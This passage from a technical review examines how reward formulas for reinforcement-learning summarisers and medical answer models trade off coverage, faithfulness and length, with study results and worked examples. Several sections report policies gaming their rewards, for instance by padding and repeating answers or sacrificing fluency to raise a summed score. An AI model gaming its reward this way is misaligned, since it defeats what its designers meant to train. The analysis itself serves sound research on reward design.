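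Their remedy was to add a score that falls as the summary's length departs from what people usually write:

$$\text{Length score} = \frac{1}{1 + (x/\rho)^{\lambda}}$$

Here $x$ is the distance between the summary's compression ratio (the source's length divided by the summary's length) and the average ratio of the human-written summaries in the training set. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how steeply the score falls as $x$ grows, whereas in *SUMONE* $\lambda$ is the weight of a penalty. With $\rho$ at 16 and $\lambda$ at 2, the score is 1 when $x$ is 0, 0.5 when $x$ is 16, and 0.2 when $x$ is 32.

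Suppose an article has 960 words and the average human ratio is 16, so the ideal summary has 60 words:

| Words in summary | Compression ratio | $x$ | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48 | 32 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 32 | 16 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 16 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 120 | 8 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 960 | 1 | 15 | 0.53 |

Halving the ideal length lowers the score much more than doubling it. Copying the whole article scores slightly better than writing half the ideal number of words, because the ratio can't fall below 1. The score is therefore good at preventing collapse but weak against excess length. That may be reasonable when collapse is the problem, but it would do little to limit the length of summaries from a policy trained mainly for coverage.

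Song and colleagues call their length score a conciseness score, but it doesn't check for redundancy, so sixty words of repetition would get full marks. Their final model scored well on quality while keeping its summaries fairly short. But they report no figures for the collapse and no run that removes only the length score, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to that score.

### Choosing between penalties, budgets and targets

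An invented example shows how the three rules differ. Suppose every sentence takes 40 tokens. For a short council notice, the first two sentences add 0.3 and 0.1 to the quality score, and any others add nothing. For a long inquiry report, the first six add 0.20, 0.18, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, and any others add 0.01 each. If the policy maximises its reward, it writes the following number of sentences:

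| Rule | Council notice | Inquiry report |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.02 per sentence | 2 | 6 |
| Budget of 160 tokens | 2 to 4 | 4 |
| Target range of 120 to 160 tokens | 3 or 4 | 4 |

The penalty's main advantage is that it adapts to the source, but it doesn't guarantee any particular length. Raising it to 0.11 would give the inquiry summary four sentences, but it would also cut the notice's summary to one sentence and lose a useful fact. The budget guarantees a maximum length but doesn't discourage padding below it. The target range keeps summaries from being too short or too long, but it forces the policy to pad the notice's summary because it rewards length even when the source contains nothing more worth including.

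A budget is therefore best when the use itself limits length, as with a phone alert or the memory of an AI agent. Adding a small penalty to the budget would remove the padding. With the figures above, the policy would write two sentences for the notice and four for the report. A target range makes more sense when summaries keep collapsing, or when readers expect a standard length. The range should depend on the type of source, because an average over notices and inquiry reports suits neither.

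None of these rules distinguishes a qualifier from filler. One way to protect qualifiers is to write them into the key facts, so that "Engineers expect repairs to take about six months" earns full credit only if the summary includes the uncertainty. This works only if the judge withholds full credit when the qualifier is missing. Another way is to penalise unneeded sentences instead of tokens. A qualifier in a sentence that carries a key fact then adds no penalty, but neither does filler in the same sentence.

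## Which ways of combining the criteria work better?

If a coverage reward produces long, inaccurate texts, a designer can give more weight to the neglected criteria, add new ones, or change the formula that combines them. Ryu and colleagues compared all three approaches, though on medical questions rather than summaries. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 prompts from RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used, and changed only the reward between runs. Changing the formula helped, but reweighting the criteria or adding new ones hardly did.

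### New weights against a new formula

The standard reward in these experiments is the weighted share of rubric items that an answer satisfies, so it measures little besides coverage. The researchers tried to repair it in several ways:

- Higher weights: a language model identified the absence-based criteria in each rubric and raised their weights.
- Generic criteria: every rubric gained one item requiring every part of the answer to be necessary, and another requiring every claim to be correct.
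- New criteria during training: a model compared the policy's current answers with the untrained model's and added further items at every step.
- Overall preference: an answer earned 1 if the judge preferred it to the untrained model's answer, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
- Harmonic mean: the reward combined coverage with precision.

Precision here is the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary, so it merges faithfulness and conciseness. A sentence counts as necessary if it earns enough of the shared credit described earlier. The reward is

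$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\times\text{precision}\times\text{coverage}}{\beta^2\times\text{precision}+\text{coverage}}$$

With $\beta$ at 1, this is the ordinary harmonic mean. A larger $\beta$ favours coverage.

In the five-sentence summary about Mill Bridge, neither the sentence with the wrong price nor the one about 1931 earns credit. If the other three pass, precision is 3/5. Coverage is 6/10, so the reward is 0.6. Deleting the sentence about 1931 would raise the reward to 0.67, while correcting the price would raise it to 0.75. Adding another true but irrelevant sentence would lower it to 0.55. Of these three edits, only correcting the price would change a pure coverage reward.

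GPT-5.4, which played no part in training, graded the results:

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | |
| Standard coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Higher weights for absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Generic criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| New criteria during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% |
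| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| Harmonic mean | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The lengths are probably in characters, since the limit was 2,000 tokens. Compared with the standard reward, the harmonic mean lowered coverage by about three points, but it more than doubled precision and cut the length by more than half.

The researchers tried only one way of raising the weights, so a much larger increase might have worked better. But the result fits how absence-based criteria work. Each penalises a particular fault, such as inventing eligibility criteria, so even a heavy weight doesn't discourage repetition or errors that nobody foresaw.

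The generic criteria apply to every sentence, but each produces a single verdict on the whole answer. In a sample of 40 answers, the untrained model wrote about 18 sentences per answer, and the credit method marked half of those sentences as unnecessary. A strict judge would fail nearly all such answers, whether they had two unnecessary sentences or twelve, so the policy would earn no reward for deleting only some of the unnecessary sentences. Precision rises a little with each of these deletions, which gives GRPO a difference in reward to learn from.

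Another run supports this explanation. The judge assessed each sentence separately for the same two qualities, necessity and correctness, but without the credit method. The score was the harmonic mean of this result and coverage. Precision reached 47.7%, compared with 27.6% for the generic criteria. This run changed both the counting and the formula, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Adding the credit method raised precision to 53.2% and increased the share of answers that GPT-5.4 preferred to the untrained model's from 44% to 68%.

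One sample answer shows how a coverage reward can make answers four times as long. A user asks whether allergies cause coughing. The model trained to maximize coverage answers the question, signs off with "Stay well! Qwen", and starts again with an additional note. It goes through allergies, antihistamines and cough suppressants a second time, signs off again, and begins a third list of medicines before the text breaks off. The standard reward doesn't penalize repeating a point, but with shared credit, repetition can lower precision.

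The overall-preference reward came close to the harmonic mean in the last column, but it trained the policy to beat the untrained model in a comparison, which is almost exactly what that column measures. Its coverage was five points lower than the harmonic mean's. A single preference also doesn't show how much weight each criterion received, which was also true of the early human comparisons on Reddit posts.

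Training on the harmonic mean avoided most of the accuracy loss caused by training on coverage, but it didn't improve accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.4 gave the untrained model 4.90 for factual correctness, the coverage-trained model 3.77 and the model trained on the harmonic mean 4.81. Conciseness fell from 5.58 to 4.49 with the harmonic mean and to 1.14 with coverage. The harmonic mean model improved on the untrained model in completeness (from 4.83 to 5.73) and safety (from 5.46 to 6.06). The coverage-trained model scored only 5.34 for completeness, although its answers satisfied more of the rubric.

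### How far to favour coverage

The harmonic mean isn't the only way to combine coverage and precision. Ryu and colleagues also trained a policy on their simple average, and tried two larger values of $\beta$:

| Formula | Coverage | Precision | Precision worth one point of coverage at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 26.2% | 55.3% | 1 |
| Harmonic mean ($\beta$ = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 4.3 |
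| $\beta$ = 1.25 | 35.8% | 49.0% | 6.6 |
| $\beta$ = 2 | 35.5% | 43.6% | 17 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the untrained model's average scores. For the harmonic means, it multiplies the exchange rate given earlier, $(\text{precision}/\text{coverage})^2$, by $\beta^2$.

The untrained model's precision was about twice its coverage, so from the start a point of coverage raised the harmonic mean much more than a point of precision did. A point of either raised the simple average equally, and the policy trained on it could improve its score by deleting unnecessary sentences without learning to supply missing facts. Its coverage ended less than four points above the untrained model's.

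Setting $\beta$ to 1.25 gave the best balance, matching the coverage of the standard reward with nearly twice the precision. Raising $\beta$ to 2 lowered precision by another five points and gained no coverage. The standard reward ignores precision altogether and reached only 35.7% coverage, so giving precision less weight would probably have added little coverage.

On science questions, the same setting ($\beta$ = 1.25) had a similar effect, with coverage of 30.4% and precision of 45.1%, compared with 31.4% and 33.5% for the standard reward. But on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions not used in training, coverage was 58.9%, below the standard reward's 64.4%. Protecting precision can therefore reduce coverage more on unfamiliar questions. Even so, when GPT-5.4 compared answers with the untrained model's, it preferred the new formula's 67.1% of the time and the standard reward's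 only 16.1%.

These preferences depend heavily on the judge's instructions. The usual instructions, from Mahmoud and colleagues, favour short, accurate answers. When the researchers switched to instructions from another study, every method they retested did better on the medical questions. A version of the harmonic mean that used precision criteria written for each prompt before training gained the most. GPT-5.4 preferred its answers to the untrained model's 20.7% of the time under the usual instructions and 88.6% under the others. The order of the $\beta$ settings also depended on the test: 1.25 beat 1 on RubricHub (89.3% against 84.8%) but lost to it on HealthBench (84.6% against 88.6%). The researchers left the coverage rewards out of this second comparison, so their long answers might also have done better under the other instructions. The figures for coverage and precision don't depend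 on these instructions, so they are the better basis for choosing a formula.

### A gate on a balanced score

A harmonic mean has also worked as the reward for clinical notes, a kind of summary. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to write these notes from doctor-patient conversations, using 800 conversations for training and another 200 for testing. The model wrote three notes for each training conversation, and the reward for each note was ten times the harmonic mean of its faithfulness and coverage. In one version, the reward was zero if the harmonic mean was below 0.6.

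| | Faithfulness | Coverage | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.844 | 0.646 | 0.732 |
| After three passes through the data | 0.899 | 0.692 | 0.782 |
| With the gate, after two passes | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.780 |

Faithfulness and coverage both rose by about five points. On ACI-Bench, a set of conversations the researchers didn't train on, the harmonic mean rose from 0.753 to 0.788 without the gate and to 0.782 with it. These results show that training on the harmonic mean can improve both criteria. The researchers didn't train a version on a weighted sum, so we can't tell whether the harmonic mean works better than a sum would.

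The scores come from the same evaluation method as the reward, so the researchers also had GPT-5 compare the model's ACI-Bench notes from before and after training. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity, and counted fewer omissions in them, especially in the patient's account and the treatment plan. It preferred the two models' notes about equally often for factual accuracy. The comparison wasn't blind, because the prompt labelled one note "Base" and the other "GRPO", and GPT-5 could easily have inferred which was supposed to be better.

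A gate on faithfulness alone encourages silence, because a note with one true claim passes easily. The gate on the harmonic mean doesn't. If every claim is true, a note passes a gate at threshold $t$ only if

$$\text{coverage} \ge \frac{t}{2-t}$$

At 0.6, this means that even a perfectly accurate note must contain about 43% of the key facts. Some invented notes show the difference:

| Note | Faithfulness | Coverage | Harmonic mean | Gate on faithfulness at 0.6 | Gate on harmonic mean at 0.6 |
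|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One true claim, from a conversation with 20 key facts | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Passes | Fails |
| Half the key facts, all claims true | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | Passes | Passes |
| All the key facts, half the claims unsupported | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | Fails | Passes |

The last row shows the gate's weakness. Because the gate treats the two criteria symmetrically, a note that covers everything can pass with half of its claims unsupported, which would be unacceptable in a medical record. The policy here started with a faithfulness of 0.84, so it did not need to pass this way, but a less accurate policy might. A designer could add a separate minimum for faithfulness, which would reject such notes without rewarding the policy for saying nothing.

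The gated version reached about the same scores after two passes through the data as the ungated version did after three. It is unclear whether gating reduced the training needed, because the researchers report no scores for the ungated version after two passes, and it may already have been nearly as good by then.

If the gate did speed up training, larger updates may be the reason. In the researchers' formula, a note's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, without the usual division by the standard deviation. Suppose three notes earn 7.5, 7.3 and 5.5. Without the gate, the third has an advantage of −1.3. With the gate, its reward drops to zero and its advantage to −4.9, and the other two advantages also grow about fourfold. Dividing by the standard deviation would remove nearly all of this difference, so a designer who uses ordinary GRPO might not get the same speedup.

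### Rules tested on news and bills

Researchers have tried several other ways of combining criteria on ordinary summaries. Some of their experiments compare these methods with a plain sum, which the clinical study did not do.

The oldest of these methods doesn't combine the scores. Pasunuru and Bansal alternated between a reward for important words and a reward for entailment from one batch to the next. They measured the results mainly by ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one, and METEOR, which also matches synonyms. The reward for important words did better on ROUGE-1, which counts single words (40.36 against 39.53), and the entailment reward did better on METEOR (20.15 against 19.84). Alternating them scored 40.43 on ROUGE-1, higher than either reward alone, and 20.02 on METEOR, between the two. In 100 comparisons with an earlier summariser,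 people judged the new summaries more relevant 55 times and less relevant 34 times. But the study doesn't compare alternation with a weighted sum, so we can't tell whether a weighted sum would have done better.

Their entailment reward already penalised short summaries. They multiplied the entailment score by the summary's length divided by the length of the human-written summary, because very short sentences had scored misleadingly well. A summary half as long as the human one could therefore earn at most half the reward. The formula also rewards excess length, since a summary twice as long as the human one gets double the reward for the same entailment score.

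Six years later, *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning* (Ryu, Do and colleagues, 2024) compared a plain sum of scores with two alternatives. The team, which is not the one behind the medical experiments, trained small summarisers with UniEval, the automatic scorer that Song and colleagues at Li Auto later used. One alternative uses the lowest of UniEval's four scores as the whole reward. The other, gradient projection, keeps the scores separate until the last step.

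A gradient is the change to a model's parameters that would raise a score fastest. If the gradients for two criteria, $g_p$ and $g_q$, conflict, meaning that $g_p \cdot g_q$ is negative, the method removes the part of each that opposes the other:

$$g_p \leftarrow g_p - \frac{g_p \cdot g_q}{\lVert g_q \rVert^2}\, g_q$$

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients are (4, 1) for coverage and (−1, 1) for faithfulness. Adding them gives (3, 2). A small step in that direction raises coverage at a rate of 14 but lowers faithfulness at a rate of 1. After projection, the sum is about (2.2, 3.7), which raises coverage slightly more slowly, at a rate of 12.5, but also raises faithfulness, at a rate of 1.5.

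On US bills, the larger of two versions of a model called BART gave these results:

| Method | Coherence | Faithfulness | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.843 |
| Sum of the scores | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.465 | 0.916 |
| Lowest score | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.869 |
| Gradient projection | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.871 |

Summing the criteria improved three of them more than the other methods did, but fluency collapsed. This is the clearest example in summarization of a policy raising its total score by doing worse on one criterion.

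The comparison may be unfair to the sum, however. Four scores added together are roughly four times as large as one, but the penalty for drifting from the original model seems to have stayed the same. The gradient projection algorithm, as written, gives each score its own penalty. The policy trained on the sum was therefore probably freer to drift into odd language. In a further run, the researchers added the training losses for the four scores rather than the scores themselves. Fluency rose to 0.872, and the four scores averaged 0.878, only slightly below the 0.886 for both new methods.

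Three experts also rated summaries of ten bills, and preferred those from both new methods to the original model's on every quality, including faithfulness (4.17 and 4.42 out of 5, up from 3.81). They didn't rate summaries from the plain-sum method. The new summaries were about half as long as the original model's, and the raters didn't check them against a list of key facts, so they may have missed important omissions. In the original summary of one news story, a thief steals a phone from a man who "lay dying in the street". In the version trained with gradient projection, he goes through his victim's pockets and takes the phone. The researchers present this shorter version as an improvement, and it does read better, but it leaves out that the victim was dying, which made the theft newsworthy.

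On news, UniEval's average rose from 0.867 to 0.885 with the lowest-score method and 0.891 with projection. QuestEval, which generates questions from the article and the summary and checks whether each text can answer the other's questions, fell from 0.594 to about 0.555 with both methods. On the bills, both measures rose. Some of the improvement, at least on news, may therefore have been specific to UniEval, which supplied the reward.

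Using the lowest score as the reward has worked less well elsewhere. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three models on general and scientific tasks. Across six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 40.6 with a reward based on the lowest criterion, 40.2 with a gate based on hard rules, and 43.5 with an equally weighted sum. The sum also scored about four points higher with both larger models. With the largest, the gate lowered the score on one general benchmark from 63.4 to 57.5. A minimum ignores every grade except the lowest, which is more likely to be a judge's mistake when a rubric has more criteria. The summary experiment had only four criteria, all graded by the same scorer, which may be why using the lowest score worked better there.

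Song and colleagues at Li Auto regard gradient projection as too expensive for large models, because it compares the gradients of every pair of criteria. Their alternative is a product, which they call hypervolume optimisation. With their default settings, the reward of summary $i$ is

$$R_i = \prod_k \min\left(0.99,\; g_{ik} - \min_j g_{jk} + 0.1\right)$$

where $g_{ik}$ is its grade on criterion $k$. Each factor measures how far the summary is above the worst one in its group, and the added 0.1 keeps the product above zero. The name comes from geometry, since with two criteria the product is the area of a rectangle whose sides are the two factors.

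Applied to the earlier summaries A (short and accurate), B (balanced) and C (complete but unreliable), the product gives these advantages:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | −1.40 | +0.89 | +0.51 |
| Hypervolume product | −0.75 | +1.41 | −0.66 |

A and C each come last on two criteria, which reduces their products to less than a tenth of B's. The product also gives small differences, which may be the judge's error, less weight than separate normalisation does. Faithfulness grades of 0.98, 0.99 and 1 become factors of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, while grades of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. However, the formula does not account for the absolute level of the grades. If every summary in a group has a faithfulness of 0.5, none loses reward relative to the others.

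With Qwen2.5-7B, the product beat the sum on most criteria:

| | Coherence | Faithfulness | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, sum | 0.908 | 0.903 | 0.922 | 0.954 |
| News, product | 0.961 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.934 |
| Bills, sum | 0.959 | 0.823 | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Bills, product | 0.964 | 0.853 | 0.939 | 0.955 |

The most useful result is that the product raised faithfulness on the bills above the untrained model's 0.843, with no loss on the other criteria, whereas the sum had left it below that level. On news, the product gave lower relevance than the sum, though still well above the untrained model's 0.874. Relevance is the closest of these criteria to coverage, so the product seems to have given up a little coverage for gains in the other three.

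UniEval supplied both the reward and the scores, as it did for the sum, and the earlier team's QuestEval results give some reason to doubt that readers would notice all of the improvement. But both models were trained on UniEval, so the bias from scoring them with the same metric affects the difference between them less than it affects their gains over the untrained model.

### Weights that change during training

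A designer can also keep the sum and let its weights change as the policy improves. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues did this in *RoSRL* for summaries made only of sentences copied from the source. A small policy chooses sentences using seven features, such as position and the number of names. The reward has five parts, and a gate rejects any summary with a number or name that isn't in the source. Training first adjusts only the reward weights, then both the reward weights and the feature weights.

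| Part of the reward | Starting weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.45 | 0.269 |
| Coverage | 0.25 | 0.226 |
| Balance between sections | 0.10 | 0.212 |
| Coherence | 0.20 | 0.192 |
| Length | 0.10 | 0.102 |

The starting weights add up to 1.1, so faithfulness began with about 41% of the total and ended with 27%, while the share for balance between sections more than doubled. This shift may do little harm when a summary is made of copied sentences, because they rarely contain invented names or numbers and their faithfulness grades probably vary little. It could be dangerous for a policy that writes its own sentences.

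If training adjusts the weights to increase the reward, it will favour whichever criteria already score well, even if a reader cares more about the others. It isn't clear how far this happened in Tran and colleagues' training. They say that the weights adapt to favour whatever most improves the summaries, and that the average reward rose from about 1.0 to 1.8. But a weighted average of grades between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, so the training must have used another scale or an additional term.

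The gate also requires a similarity of at least 0.35 between the summary and the source, based on how many character edits it would take to turn one into the other. The average news summary had 124 words and the average article 696. Comparing whole texts of those lengths would give a similarity of at most about 0.18, so the check presumably compares smaller pieces. A designer who applied the threshold to whole texts would reject nearly every short summary.

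After training, the UniEval relevance score rose from 0.514 to 0.618 on news and from 0.546 to 0.641 on bills, and faithfulness also improved slightly. Training changed both the policy and the reward's weights from their starting values, so the results don't show that changing the reward's weights helped.

Focal Reward provides a better test, although it doesn't involve summaries. Huang and colleagues calculate new weights for each group of answers, shifting emphasis to the criteria on which the policy still does badly:

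$$w_k^{\text{new}} \propto w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^2$$

Here $w_k$ is the starting weight and $P_k$ is the group's average grade on criterion $k$, with higher-reward answers counting for more. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the weight above zero, and a final rescaling keeps the total weight the same. The judge's grades don't change, so the extra calculation takes little compute.

This raised each of the three models' average score on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.5 points compared with the best fixed weights. The largest gains were on hard criteria, those where the untrained model scored below 5 out of 10. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general tasks, the share of answers that passed these criteria rose from 39.2% with fixed weights to 47.4%. Scores on easy criteria hardly changed. The answers were also 17% to 32% shorter than with fixed weights, though still much longer than the untrained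 models'.

Continual adjustment was essential. When the researchers calculated the weights once and froze them, the average over four general benchmarks was 46.0, about the same as with equal weights. Weights based on the policy's weaknesses soon go out of date as those weaknesses change.

For summaries, the method has a serious drawback if faithfulness is supposed to come first. Suppose a designer gives faithfulness 60% of the weight, and the policy's summaries have these average grades:

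| Criterion | Starting weight | Average grade | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 60% | 0.95 | 2.5% |
| Coverage | 20% | 0.50 | 84% |
| Conciseness | 20% | 0.80 | 13.5% |

Because the policy is already mostly faithful, the formula nearly removes faithfulness from the reward, leaving mostly coverage. The policy can then add facts with little penalty for errors. If faithfulness falls to 0.8 while coverage rises to 0.7, the weight of faithfulness recovers to 48%, but by then one claim in five lacks support. Huang and colleagues saw no such decline on their easy criteria, which include fluency and correct formatting. But a policy can usually improve the content of an answer without making it less fluent, while each fact it adds to a summary could be wrong.

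A designer could avoid this by fixing the weight of faithfulness and letting the other weights change. In the example, faithfulness would stay at 60%, and the formula would split the remaining 40% into about 34% for coverage and 6% for conciseness. Training would still focus on missing facts, but an unsupported claim would reduce the reward as much late in training as at the start.

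## How should weights be chosen and checked?

Fixing the weight of faithfulness stops it from drifting during training, but the designer still has to choose a value, such as 30% or 60%. The designer can ask experts, infer the weights from which summaries people prefer, or let a model decide.

### Where weights come from

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, not to summarise. For each question, a language model wrote a rubric based on a reference answer, which stood in for an expert, and labelled every item. The researchers then chose a numerical weight for each label. The last column is calculated from the other two.

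| Label | Weight | Share of items, medical rubrics | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | 30.7% | 42% |
| Important | 0.7 | 34.1% | 33% |
| Optional | 0.3 | 22.1% | 9% |
| Pitfall | 0.9 | 13.1% | 16% |

An answer earns a pitfall's weight by avoiding the mistake.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Its rubric has two essential items, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, whose weights add up to 5.3. An answer that gets the dose wrong but satisfies every other item still earns 4.3/5.3, or 81% of the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation, because easier items make up for a critical one. A weight of 1.0 makes an essential item count only somewhat more than an important one, although most people would take "essential" to mean that an answer without the item fails.

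In another version, the judge read the labelled rubric and gave the whole answer a single rating from 1 to 10, deciding for itself how much each label counted. This version did best overall. A model trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on ratings without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. The HealthBench result may partly reflect the judge's preferences, since GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the final grades. The researchers found fixed weights easier to interpret but harder to tune.

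The labels may not have helped. In a separate test on HealthBench, the full rubrics scored 37.2% with labels and 38.8% without them. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%. In a related comparison, rubrics written with a reference answer scored 35.9%, and those written without one scored 32.0%. The content of the rubrics seems to have mattered more than the weighting.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from weights. In its method, a language model compares every pair of criteria, picks the more important one, and revises comparisons that contradict each other. The resulting weights improved the accuracy of predicted preferences by up to 5.8% over equal weights. Training a small model with them raised its win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval by 41%, compared with 14% for equal weights. But according to the paper, the model may lack the knowledge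 to judge importance in fields such as healthcare. The method also needs many comparisons, because a rubric with 26 criteria, about the average in Mahmoud and colleagues' sample, has 325 pairs.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, list preference data as another source of weights. A common way to use such data is to have people choose between pairs of summaries, have a judge grade both on each criterion, and find the weights that best predict the choices:

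$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\sum_k w_k\,(g_{Ak}-g_{Bk})\right)}$$

People usually find it easier to choose between two summaries than to put a number on faithfulness. But weights estimated from these choices will reflect only the faults people notice. Without the source, they will miss most invented details and omissions, so faithfulness and coverage will get too little weight. The data also need enough pairs that differ on each criterion. If only 20 pairs in 1,000 differ in faithfulness, its weight will depend on those 20 choices.

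### Fixing the worst and best results first

The question "Is coverage more important than faithfulness?" has no definite answer, because it doesn't specify how much of each is at stake. Decision analysts avoid this problem with swing weighting, a method that *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020) traces to work by von Winterfeldt and Edwards in the 1980s. *Method Chunks Selection by Multicriteria Techniques* (2009) describes the basic idea, which is to start with every criterion in a bad state and ask an expert what to improve first. For a summary rubric, the steps would be:

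1. Specify the worst and best result on each criterion.
2. Imagine a summary with the worst result on all of them.
3. Ask an expert which criterion to raise from worst to best first, and rate that improvement 100.
4. Ask the expert to rate the other improvements relative to it.
5. Divide each rating by the total to get the weights.

Suppose a patient is allergic to penicillin but not to codeine. The worst note omits the penicillin allergy, invents a codeine allergy and gives the patient's history twice. A doctor might rate the improvements like this:

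| Improvement | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Add the penicillin allergy | 100 | 0.80 |
| Remove the invented codeine allergy | 20 | 0.16 |
| Delete the repeated history | 5 | 0.04 |

These ratings are hypothetical, but their order is plausible. The omission could be fatal, while the invented allergy would more often lead to a different painkiller. It could still do real harm if the alternatives suit the patient badly.

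Now suppose the worst invention is a tenfold overdose of morphine in the treatment plan. The doctor might rate removing it 100, adding the penicillin allergy 80 and deleting the repetition 4. The weight of faithfulness rises from 0.16 to 0.54, and the weight of coverage falls from 0.80 to 0.43, only because the worst case for faithfulness has changed. The doctor still considers the omission 20 times as serious as the repetition.

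The ratings need one more adjustment before they can serve as weights in a reward. If correcting a fault has a rating of $s_k$ and raises the grade on criterion $k$ by $r_k$, then

$$w_k \propto \frac{s_k}{r_k}$$

In a note with 40 claims about a conversation with 20 key facts, the missing allergy lowers coverage by 0.05, and the invented one lowers faithfulness by 0.025. Coverage therefore needs only 2.5 times the weight of faithfulness for the omission to lower the reward five times as much as the invention.

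Even then, a single weight for coverage makes the penicillin allergy count no more than any other key fact, such as the patient's preference for morning appointments. It is safer to give allergies their own criteria, such as "records every allergy mentioned" and "records no allergy that the conversation doesn't support". Each is either met or not, so $r_k$ is 1 and the ratings can set the weights directly.

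*Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study of an invasive species, criticizes swing weighting for making experts judge unnatural combinations in which every attribute but one is at its worst. *Prioritising data items for business analytics* asks instead about improving from average to the top 10%. A designer could likewise start from a typical summary by the untrained policy, which is closer to the summaries that training will compare. The invasive species study also uses experts' answers to define a range of weights instead of a single set. If the same summary wins throughout that range, the exact weights don't matter much.

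Apart from the effect of spread described earlier, the judge can also change how much a criterion affects the reward. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's "reward gain" as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus the average for answers that don't. Suppose the judge gives an average of 0.9 to summaries that include all allergies and 0.1 to those that omit some, but 0.6 to summaries with no invented allergies and 0.4 to those with some. With equal weights, omitting an allergy then changes the reward four times as much as inventing one.

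Correcting each criterion's scores by dividing them by its gain made rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, even though the researchers calculated the gains from the true labels. This is partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors. Limiting how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers worked better. Rewriting a vague criterion so that the judge can apply it decisively may also be better than raising its weight.

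### How the use changes the order

The harm from a fault depends on what the reader does next and whether the reader can check the source. These examples are hypothetical:

| | Clinical note | News summary | Software agent's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious omission | A penicillin allergy | The court dropped the charges | The agent has already sent a payment |
| Serious invention | A dose that nobody prescribed | An accusation against a named person | All the tests passed |
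| Access to the source | Possible, but slow | Usually one click away | Often none |

For news summaries, faithfulness should usually come first. Readers who want more detail can open the article, but a false accusation may spread among people who never read it. Coverage of the main point still needs a high weight, because "Police charged the mayor with fraud" is accurate but misleading if the article reports that a court has since dismissed the charges. Inference should get little weight, and conciseness can rank above coverage of minor details.

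In a rubric for clinical notes, omitting or inventing an allergy, medicine, dose or diagnosis should count more than any other fault, so neither coverage nor faithfulness should rank first as a whole. The remaining key facts should come next and conciseness last, though a note that buries an allergy in repetition can be as dangerous as one that omits it.

An agent's record may replace the history it summarises, in which case nobody can recover what it omits. Completed actions and unresolved problems therefore need high coverage. If the record omits a payment, the agent may send it again, and if the record wrongly lists all the tests as passed, the agent may stop too early. The ranking of the criteria also depends on the agent's tools. The *SUMONE* results suggested that a lost fact matters less if the agent can look it up again, so an agent that can search its full history can use a shorter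 record.

In clinical summaries, the total harm from a kind of fault depends on how often it occurs as well as how serious it is. In the evaluation of patient-chart summaries mentioned earlier, omissions outnumbered hallucinations by about nine to one, so a hallucination would have to be about nine times as harmful as an omission, on average, for the two to do equal total harm. In the emergency-department evaluation, the two were almost equally common, so they would do about equal harm if they were equally serious. Clinicians would have to rate how serious each kind of fault is.

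A fault's weight should reflect the harm from one instance, not these frequencies. A common fault already lowers the reward in more summaries than a rare one, so raising its weight for being common would count frequency twice. The frequencies are more useful for choosing training examples, since GRPO can't discourage a dangerous fault that hardly ever appears in a group.

### Checking the weights

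A designer can do the first check before training by recalculating the rewards under different weights for summaries the judge has already graded, which takes very little computation. Among the earlier summaries A (short and accurate), B (balanced) and C (complete but unreliable), B wins when faithfulness has between 18% and 70% of the weight and the other three criteria share the rest equally. C wins below that range, and A wins above it. A faithfulness weight of 40% is therefore safe for this group, but at 68% a small change in weight or a small error by the judge could change which summary wins.

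This calculation doesn't show what a policy will learn, because training produces summaries that aren't in the sample. To find that out, the designer has to train a few small models, keeping the data, judge and drift penalty the same and changing one weight at a time so that it's easier to tell which weight caused the result. Halving and doubling the faithfulness weight would be a reasonable start.

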